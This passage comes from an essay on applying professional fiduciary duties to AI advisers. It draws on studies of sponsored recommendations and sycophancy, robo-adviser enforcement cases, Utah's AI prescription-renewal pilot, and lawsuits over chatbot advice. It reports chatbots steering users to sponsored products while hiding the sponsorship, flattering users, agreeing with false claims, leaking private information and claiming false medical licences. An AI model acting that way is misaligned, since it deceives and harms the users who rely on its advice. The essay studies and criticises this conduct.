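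Telling a model to be loyal may not make it loyal. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it usually recommended the sponsored flight more often than it did without that instruction. This is a problem for Nay's idea of giving a model the fiduciary standard and relying on the model to apply it. A company would have to test whether the model's advice meets the standard.

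Maier and colleagues found that users had more success by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in the open models. But few people would think to ask, and someone who needs money today may not compare lenders at all. The percentages also depend on which AI model grades the answers. For the same set of replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%.

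### Disclosure, and the rules on adverts in chatbots

Candour requires an adviser to disclose conflicts of interest. When models in Wu and colleagues' study brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed the sponsorship, but it also almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted.

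Even clear disclosure may not help users much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table gives the average score.

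| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

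The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is evidence against Erickson's suggestion that a company could keep a conflict of interest if it disclosed the conflict, and in favour of Lange's rule that the company should remove the conflict if it can. The stakes were low, though, and people might take more notice of a label when choosing a pension. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average, and the experiment measures influence rather than harm.

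Microsoft has shown labelled adverts in its chatbot since 2023. Google added adverts to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began a pilot in ChatGPT in early 2026, as Maier and colleagues note. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

When OpenAI announced its adverts, it said they would be labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and would not influence them. It also said it would not show them to under-18s or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The nearest equivalent in Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It had no significant effect compared with the search engine. Most of the influence came from the chatbot's own words, so a rule that keeps sponsors out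 of the answer looks much more useful than a label, but users can't check whether a company is following it.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

An assistant can also fail users by telling them what they want to hear. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a message advising people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. The two names refer to the same drug, and the models could match them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still complied with every request of this kind. When the researchers told them that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, both models rejected 94% of the requests. Under the Hand formula, it would be hard to justify leaving out a precaution that takes only one sentence.

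ChatGPT Health was less easily swayed. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that its advice in borderline cases changed 13% of the time when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

Flattery is harder to deter because people like it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the AI again. Companies do sometimes act, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. But a company that keeps the flattery because it brings users back has the conflict over engagement that Lange describes.

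### Keeping secrets

Researchers have done less to test confidentiality. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models would pass on private information when doing so was inappropriate. GPT-4 revealed it in 39% of the cases where people would have kept quiet. That model is now very old, and testing a model covers only part of the duty of confidentiality.

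The company's own use of conversations may matter more. King and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Conversations can also be used for advertising, which would probably lose a doctor her licence if she did it with what patients told her in confidence. Meta began using conversations with its AI to choose adverts in December 2025, though it said it would exclude subjects such as health and religion.

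### Which comparison a court would need

Suppose 1,000 people with a medical emergency describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and it tells 900 of them to go to hospital. Doctors reading the same messages would have sent 960, and the best competing chatbot 930. Without any advice, 700 would have gone. If everyone follows the advice, the chatbot does worse than doctors and its best competitor but still gets 200 more people to hospital than no advice would.

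A court would compare the chatbot with doctors under the professional standard of care, and with other systems available at the time under Abbott's "reasonable computer" standard. To decide causation, it would also consider what the user would have done without advice. A regulator deciding whether to allow the chatbot should care most about the extra 200 people.

Few tests make all of these comparisons. Cai and colleagues compared AI systems with one another, Vals AI compared them with lawyers, and the Oxford study compared chatbot users with people who mostly used search engines. The Oxford result is a problem for companies that defend their errors by pointing to people with no other help, because chatbot users did no better than the control group. However, the study tested models from 2024, and people simulating an illness may put less effort into a conversation than people who are ill.

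Loyalty, candour and confidentiality need different comparisons from the duty of care.

| Duty | Relevant tests | Comparison a court would need |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Triage, legal research, suitability of portfolios | A professional or another AI system given the same messages |
| Loyalty | Sponsored flights, loans and books | The same system without the sponsor's money |
| Candour | Undisclosed sponsorship, agreement with false claims | What the company or model knew and what the user was told |
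| Confidentiality | Revealing private information, use of chats for training and adverts | What the user agreed to and where the information went |

Loyalty is easier to test in software than in a human adviser. A company can put the same 10,000 questions to its assistant with and without the sponsor's instructions and count how often the recommendation changes, whereas a human broker can't repeat last year's advice as if there had been no commission. If the sponsor's influence came through training, the company would also need a version of the model trained without it, which outsiders could seldom build themselves.

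## Automated advisers already working under professional rules

A few automated advisers already operate under professional rules. American investment firms have used software to manage savings for more than a decade, an English law firm uses AI to recover debts, and a company in Utah uses it to renew prescriptions. All three systems do a much narrower job than ChatGPT or Claude.

### Investment firms that advise through software

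A robo-adviser is a service that asks a client questions online, chooses a portfolio and manages it with little human involvement. In the United States, the firm that runs the software registers under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as a firm of human advisers would. The firm owes the fiduciary duty and must appoint a chief compliance officer, but the software needs no licence.

The duty of care requires advice that suits the client, which a human adviser works out by talking to her. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) explains that robo-advisers mostly rely on a questionnaire about her goals, her tolerance for risk and when she will need the money. Suppose she says she wants the fastest possible growth but is also buying a house next year. A human adviser would ask which matters more. In guidance published in 2017, SEC staff told robo-advisers to consider whether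 their questionnaires collect enough information and pick up contradictions like this one. SEC staff also told them to explain clearly what the algorithm does and what its limits are.

Firms can also narrow their service by agreeing with clients on what it covers, though a fiduciary can't ask clients to waive the duty itself. Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisers rarely go beyond managing a portfolio. So a robo-adviser that invests a client's $20,000 sensibly probably hasn't breached its duty just because she should have paid off her credit card first.

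The SEC's largest case against a robo-adviser concerned loyalty and candour. Charles Schwab charged no advisory fee for its service, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, but required clients to keep part of their money in cash. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022), the cash made up 6% to 29.4% of client assets from 2015 to 2018. Schwab's bank lent this cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid.

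Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports that the SEC found Schwab had set the amount to make up for not charging an advisory fee. Schwab's own analyses had shown that the cash would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

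Suppose a client had $50,000 in the service for a year, with $10,000 in cash earning 0.5% and the rest in investments earning 6%. Holding that cash instead of investing it cost her $550, whereas a competitor charging the common 0.25% fee would have cost her $125. The cash would have reduced her losses in a year when markets fell, so not every client lost money on it every year. But she couldn't compare the two services properly without knowing why the cash was there.

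Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in 2022, more than seven years after the practice began, without admitting or denying the findings. According to LexBlog, the $187 million consisted of almost $46 million of profits, about $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty, all of which was to go to the affected investors. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its compliance. The software had done what the firm designed it to do, so a test of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The SEC instead had to compare Schwab's internal analyses with what the firm told clients.

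Other cases involved firms that didn't do what they had promised. Wealthfront told clients it would watch for wash sales but didn't. In a wash sale, an investor sells something at a loss and soon buys it back, which can cancel the tax benefit. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax-saving programme, and the firm paid $250,000 in 2018. Betterment paid $9 million in 2023, partly because it had started scanning some accounts for tax savings every other day instead of daily without telling clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost a total of about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Clients generally can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act itself, so enforcement of its fiduciary duty depends heavily on the SEC noticing such problems.

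In 2023, the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive software to deal with investors. The rule would have required them to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, even if they disclosed it. Lange proposes a similar sequence of steps for AI developers. Firms objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to include spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers still owe their existing fiduciary duty, under which they can often keep a conflict if the client gives informed consent.

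Some evidence suggests that robo-advisers help clients. In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?*, Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus studied a large American service that combines software with human advisers. Clients who joined held fewer individual stocks and actively managed funds, and earned better returns for the risk they took. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the fiduciary duty, because there was no similar service without that duty to compare it with. Feng and colleagues also point out that robo-advisers may favour their owners' funds, as human advisers do when commissions reward it.

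### A law firm that recovers small debts

Garfield is the first law firm in England to provide its services entirely through an AI system. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the firm began by helping businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with a quantum physicist.

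The firm owes its clients the same duties as any other law firm. The Solicitors Regulation Authority says that named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as head of legal practice and head of finance, the two roles mainly responsible for a firm's compliance. Clients therefore know who is accountable if they have a complaint, but the person checking the system also has a stake in its success.

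Solicitor News reports that before authorising Garfield, the SRA examined how the firm would check the AI's output, keep clients' information confidential and deal with conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step. It can't suggest case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. The firm also agreed to supervise early cases more closely.

The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that Garfield doesn't advise on the merits of a case. This is a large omission. Suppose a builder is owed £6,000 by a customer who says the work was defective. Garfield can help him demand the money and file a claim, but it won't tell him whether the customer's defence is likely to succeed. He may pay a court fee to pursue a case that a solicitor would have told him to drop. Requiring his approval for each step also gives him little protection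 if he can't judge whether the step is sensible.

The SRA said it would monitor Garfield closely. There is still little public evidence of how often its documents contain mistakes or how much money it recovers, so the case is more useful for learning how to authorise an AI law firm than for judging how well one performs.

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try, under supervision, things the usual rules forbid. Companies owned by non-lawyers could offer legal services, and some could use software or trained non-lawyers to give advice. The court's innovation office sorted the companies by risk and made them report regularly. Its published reports recorded roughly one complaint of harm per several thousand services.

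This low complaint rate is reassuring about gross misconduct but is much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. As with negligent injuries in hospitals, most victims probably don't complain, and a client who misses a benefit may never learn that she was entitled to it. Many of the sandbox's services also came from ordinary lawyers working for companies with unusual owners, so the complaint rate doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes.

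### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has also let an AI system do part of a doctor's job. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a service that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Its chatbot checks a patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

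The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 for a 12-month term. Under it, the state's licensing division promises not to treat the renewals as unlawful practice. Doctronic takes full responsibility for running the system, and patients keep every right to sue. The company can't sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed, which is stricter than the rules most chatbot companies set themselves.

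A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says this doctor is responsible and still subject to the usual licensing standards. But under the signed agreement, the licensing division won't enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor who only provides her name for the AI's renewals and has no contact with the patient. A patient could still sue her, but she seems to face less risk of losing her licence.

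The original list covered 191 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It left out injectable drugs and controlled substances such as opioids. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot also excluded drugs that need regular laboratory tests. However, the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The office later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

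Doctors check the AI's work less as the pilot goes on. The table compares Doctronic's original terms with those of Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla's terms come from *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| First | A doctor approves every renewal before it goes out, for 250 patients | A doctor approves every prescription before it goes out, for 100 patients |
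| Second | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards each day, for 500 patients |
| Third | Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

The office has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can move on. Under the old rule, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners alone after doctors had checked hundreds of prescriptions for blood pressure pills and hardly any for blood thinners. However, the second stage may be looser than planned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, whereas the signed agreement required a review of every case.

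### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical board learned about the pilot from news reports when it launched in January 2026, and its members asked the state to suspend it that spring. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose or notice a new drug interaction (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians raised similar concerns about letting the AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

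The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That answered the objection only for the first stage, because the pilot is meant to end those reviews. Doctronic argues more persuasively that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the chatbot's questions may be more thorough than current practice. A fair test would compare the AI with both the checks doctors actually make on renewals and the checks they should make.

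The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, lists better access to records and clearer terms on liability among the improvements to the pilot.

Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which can include software that makes treatment decisions. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

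### What the renewal data show

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI instead referred a case to a doctor, the reviewers thought the referral was right 69% of the time and too cautious the rest of the time.

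If these rates held for 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would accept. It would refer the other 280 to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Most of its mistakes would therefore be on the cautious side, but a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for a doctor can also come to harm.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody seems to have sent the approved cases to a second doctor. The presentation to the board has a better comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

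Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, though the state has ordered an independent evaluation. The doctors also relied on the information the AI had collected. If a patient didn't mention her dizziness and the AI didn't ask about it, the reviewer might approve the renewal, as the AI did. Many participants in the Oxford study left out important symptoms.

In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published about three months after the launch, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated none of the reported disagreements between the AI and doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

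A clean record over a few months can't rule out rare harms. Even if 250 patients had used the service without a serious injury, the true rate of such injuries could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. And because a doctor approved every renewal, the record is weak evidence of what would happen without one. The pilot was still in its first stage in August 2026, and the office had no firm evidence of benefits when it published its update. Doctronic's initial term ended in October, and the office would decide whether to extend it.

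### Insurance as a condition of doing business

A duty to compensate injured clients only helps them if the company can pay. The SRA requires companies like Garfield to carry at least £3 million of cover for each claim. Its rules also limit what insurers can exclude, so an insurer worried about the risks of AI must charge the firm more or refuse to cover it. The SEC doesn't require investment advisers to carry professional liability insurance. Schwab could afford to pay $187 million, but a small robo-adviser might not be able to pay for a serious mistake.

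The main terms that Doctronic signed required adequate "financial resources" without mentioning insurance. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* now says that before enrolling a patient, every company in its medical pilots must either have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself. The office also bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Self-insurance is a weak requirement for a start-up, which may have little money left by the time patients sue. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). The health law scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company would bear the same responsibility as the doctor who signs.

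Insurers normally set prices by looking at past claims, and there are very few for AI advice. Suppose one renewal in 50,000 led to a payment of $250,000. The insurer would have to charge $5 per renewal just to cover its losses, which is more than the $4 Doctronic charges the patient. If the rate were one in 500,000, the insurer would need only 50 cents. A pilot with a few thousand renewals would probably produce no claims in either case, so the insurer couldn't use it to work out which price is right. A new version of the model could also make past claims a poor guide to future ones.

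An AI's mistake can also lead to many claims at once. American doctors commonly have malpractice policies that pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty update led an AI to injure 100 people and each claimed $100,000, the claims would total $10 million, and such a policy would leave $7 million unpaid.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted wording that excludes almost any use of AI from several kinds of liability policy. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Others sell cover made for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model first and offers cover that pays if the model's performance later falls well below the tested level.

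Insurers can therefore act as a second regulator. An insurer might cover an AI that renews prescriptions for 190 familiar drugs but refuse to cover the same AI if it diagnosed new illnesses. In Utah, a company that couldn't afford to insure itself would then have to stay out of diagnosis. But insurers care about the claims they pay, so a premium could be low because the advice is safe or because the people it harms don't sue. Insurers also gain nothing when a service helps people, so they may refuse to cover one that does far more good than harm.

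### How far these cases extend to general chatbots

The cases suggest that regulators can impose professional duties on a company that advises through software, at least when the job is narrow and someone is clearly responsible. When the job is narrow, the regulator can decide beforehand what the system may do and what it must pass to a person. Reviewers can also check the results more easily, because they can ask the same few questions about every renewal. Naming a responsible person helps less if that person can't realistically check the work or faces no penalty for getting it wrong.

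None of these examples involves a general-purpose chatbot. Garfield can refuse to discuss case law, and Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments that doctors have approved. Someone using ChatGPT might ask about a rash, her rent arrears and her pension in one conversation, and no regulator could write a list of permitted answers for all of that. A general chatbot could send some requests to a regulated service, such as prescription renewals to one like Doctronic's, but for many questions no such service exists.

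The Advisers Act might apply more widely than the other rules, because it covers firms that advise people about securities for compensation, whatever technology they use. It exempts publishers whose advice is the same for every reader. A chatbot that recommends funds based on a user's finances probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, but its owner could argue that it sells a general assistant, not investment advice.

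Doctronic also runs a free, anonymous general health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats when the company applied for the pilot. Its agreement with Utah explicitly excludes the chatbot. A patient who renews her blood pressure pills through the pilot has a doctor's name on the prescription and a state office to complain to. If she asks the free chatbot whether she can stop taking the same pills, the pilot's rules don't apply to the answer.

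## Lawsuits and enforcement over AI advice

General chatbots fall outside schemes like Utah's, so courts and regulators handle disputes about their advice under older laws on unlicensed practice, defective products and deceptive marketing. Most of these cases have settled or are still at an early stage, so courts have tested very few of the allegations.

### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

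Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is the simplest case of alleged unlicensed practice. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. It later claimed seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

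The state wants a court order to stop this under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids unlicensed people from practising medicine or offering to. The company declined to comment on the suit, but said in a statement that disclaimers already told users to treat the characters as fiction (White, 2026, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*). It also said that users should not rely on characters for professional advice (Michigan Public, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

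The company could also argue that it isn't responsible for a character that a user made. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and Newsday notes that the case could help decide whether it covers chatbots. A user created Emilie, but if the state's account is accurate, the company's model generated the false licence number during the conversation, so the state has the better argument on this point.

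Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. Yet White reports that between February and May, the state's complaint system for unlicensed practice by chatbots received only 18 complaints, counting all chatbots. As with malpractice, complaints seem to be a poor guide to how often unlicensed practice occurs.

Sites other than Character.AI also have such characters. Reporters at Spotlight PA, a news organisation, tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). A character on one site, Talkie, gave its number as 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

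A character on Replika at first declined to give medical advice and gave a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Someone who writes the role herself is much harder to mislead than someone who finds a ready-made psychiatrist character. Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, so a court may have to decide whether obvious role play counts as offering to practise medicine.

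A false licence number is easy to prove and fairly easy to prevent. But a court order that only bans false credentials would not necessarily improve the advice, because a company could stop its characters from claiming licences and still let them diagnose depression badly.

### Patients who sued OpenAI

Three suits filed in 2026 accuse OpenAI of practicing without a license by giving advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued in San Francisco in July over a blood clot in his lungs. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice allegedly often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

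In September, another man alleged that ChatGPT had broken California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

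The epilepsy suit closely resembles the invented diazepam example. To win on negligence, the parents would have to show that the schedule was careless and that their daughter would have lived without it. OpenAI could argue that she had already decided to stop the drug, or that she left out something a doctor would have known. As of early December, none of the three suits was known to have led to a finding against OpenAI.

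Proving that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence might not be enough to win a lawsuit. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that a chiropractor without a medical licence had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence was not evidence of negligence, because only a lack of skill or care could have injured her. But the court would hold him to the standard of a licensed doctor, because he had offered to treat her as a doctor would. New York later changed the rule about licences by statute, so unlicensed medical practice now counts as initial evidence of negligence if it causes an injury.

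If courts treated ChatGPT the same way, claimants could hold its advice to the professional standard of care, which is stricter about mistakes no competent doctor would make. They would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury.

### Legal advice, and an unusual claimant

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. The insurer alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim against it asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had misled her. It says she dismissed the lawyer after reading the answer, then used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case and file dozens of documents. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, abusing the court process and interfering with the settlement. It wants about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

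Nippon is asking for more than it could normally get from a human lawyer. Lawyers generally owe no duty of care to their client's opponent, because such a duty would make them hold back in defending the client. The woman would be a more natural claimant, if bad advice made her lose a good lawyer and pursue a hopeless case.

What counts as practising law is also unclear. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) notes that the definition differs between states and sometimes amounts to whatever lawyers do. In 2014, South Carolina's Supreme Court found that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, was not practising law. In 1967, New York's highest court overturned a ruling against Norman Dacey, a non-lawyer whose best-selling book on avoiding probate gave every reader the same general advice.

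A chatbot that reads a tenant's eviction notice and tells her how to respond does something more personal than either Dacey or LegalZoom did. These precedents would help OpenAI much less in defending that advice than in defending a general explanation of how evictions work.

### Whether a relationship arose, and whether disclaimers prevent one

Malpractice claims generally require a professional relationship. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the person being sued must have agreed to give advice under some kind of contract. But courts have sometimes accepted very little as an agreement. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman spoke to a lawyer for less than an hour about her husband's paralysis after medical treatment. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case and charged nothing. By the time she consulted another lawyer, it was too late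 to sue. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the first lawyer had been her lawyer and upheld an award of about $650,000.

The woman in *Togstad* asked about her own problem, got a definite answer and relied on it, much as a chatbot user might. But she was talking to a lawyer in his office, and he hadn't told her that he wasn't acting for her. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, forbid users from getting tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved. Bloomberg Law reports that the October 2025 update to those terms didn't change how ChatGPT behaves, and that the chatbot still gives legal advice and drafts contracts.

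OpenAI could use the terms as evidence that it never agreed to act as anyone's lawyer or doctor, and perhaps to argue that the user was careless to rely on the answer. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches AI policy, told Bloomberg Law that the company could also countersue a user for breaking the terms, but he was unsure whether the terms would be enough to protect it.

A court might give a disclaimer little weight if the product contradicts it. If ChatGPT asks a user about her symptoms, considers her test results and tells her to stay at home, a general statement in the terms that it isn't a doctor gives her little guidance on how to treat that answer. Warnings within conversations have also become rarer. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon for the Petrie-Flom Center, cites a fall in the share of AI answers with medical disclaimers from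 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce terms that excuse carelessness. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital made patients sign away their right to sue for negligence before it would admit them. California's Supreme Court held the waiver invalid, partly because patients needed the service and had no real chance to negotiate. Chatbot users can't negotiate either, but a company could argue that they don't need a chatbot the way a sick person needs a hospital. This argument is weaker for people who can't afford a professional.

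Terms of use can also send disputes to private arbitration, where other users may never hear about the result. But in a Texas suit against Character Technologies, an arbitrator found that a minor's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and the judge let the case resume, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

### *Garcia* and the law of defective products

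Product liability avoids the question of whether a professional relationship existed, because a manufacturer can owe a duty to anyone its product might foreseeably injure. Megan Garcia relied on it when she sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot designed to seem human had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). She also sued the company's founders and Google.

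Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as it protects books and films. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to continue, but only so far as they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it.

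FIRE, a free-speech organisation, thinks the judge barely considered the issue. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), it argued that she took too narrow a view of what counts as speech. Character Technologies asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that its users have a right to receive information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The case settled before an appeals court decided the question.

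Etkin and Joralemon see *Garcia* as a sign that courts may soon treat AI advice as a product subject to strict liability. That seems too hopeful for people injured by bad advice, because the judge distinguished the app from its ideas. An app that lacks age checks can be defective whatever its characters say. But if ChatGPT gives someone a dangerous tapering schedule, the harm comes from the content of the answer.

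In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopaedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The judges distinguished books from aeronautical charts. Other courts had treated charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, more like a compass than a book about navigation.

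A chatbot's answer has something in common with both. It consists of words, but the user may follow it step by step, and the company can test for errors and correct them in a way the mushroom publisher couldn't. A claimant would probably do best to focus on a flaw in the system, such as the company's failure to check drug doses, and treat the bad answer as evidence.

The First Amendment might not protect bad advice even if a court treated it as speech. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a charity wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to help people answer debt-collection suits. A federal appeals court agreed that New York's ban on such advice restricts speech, but held that the ban had to meet only a moderately demanding test because it applies regardless of what the volunteers advise. A state could make the same argument to defend a licensing rule for AI legal advice.

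Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle *Garcia* and several other suits in January 2026. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies didn't disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Jones dates the final dismissal to October.

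The lawsuits may still have changed the product. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) says that the company later added messages directing users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Senators and regulators were also pressing the company at the time, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

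### The learned intermediary rule

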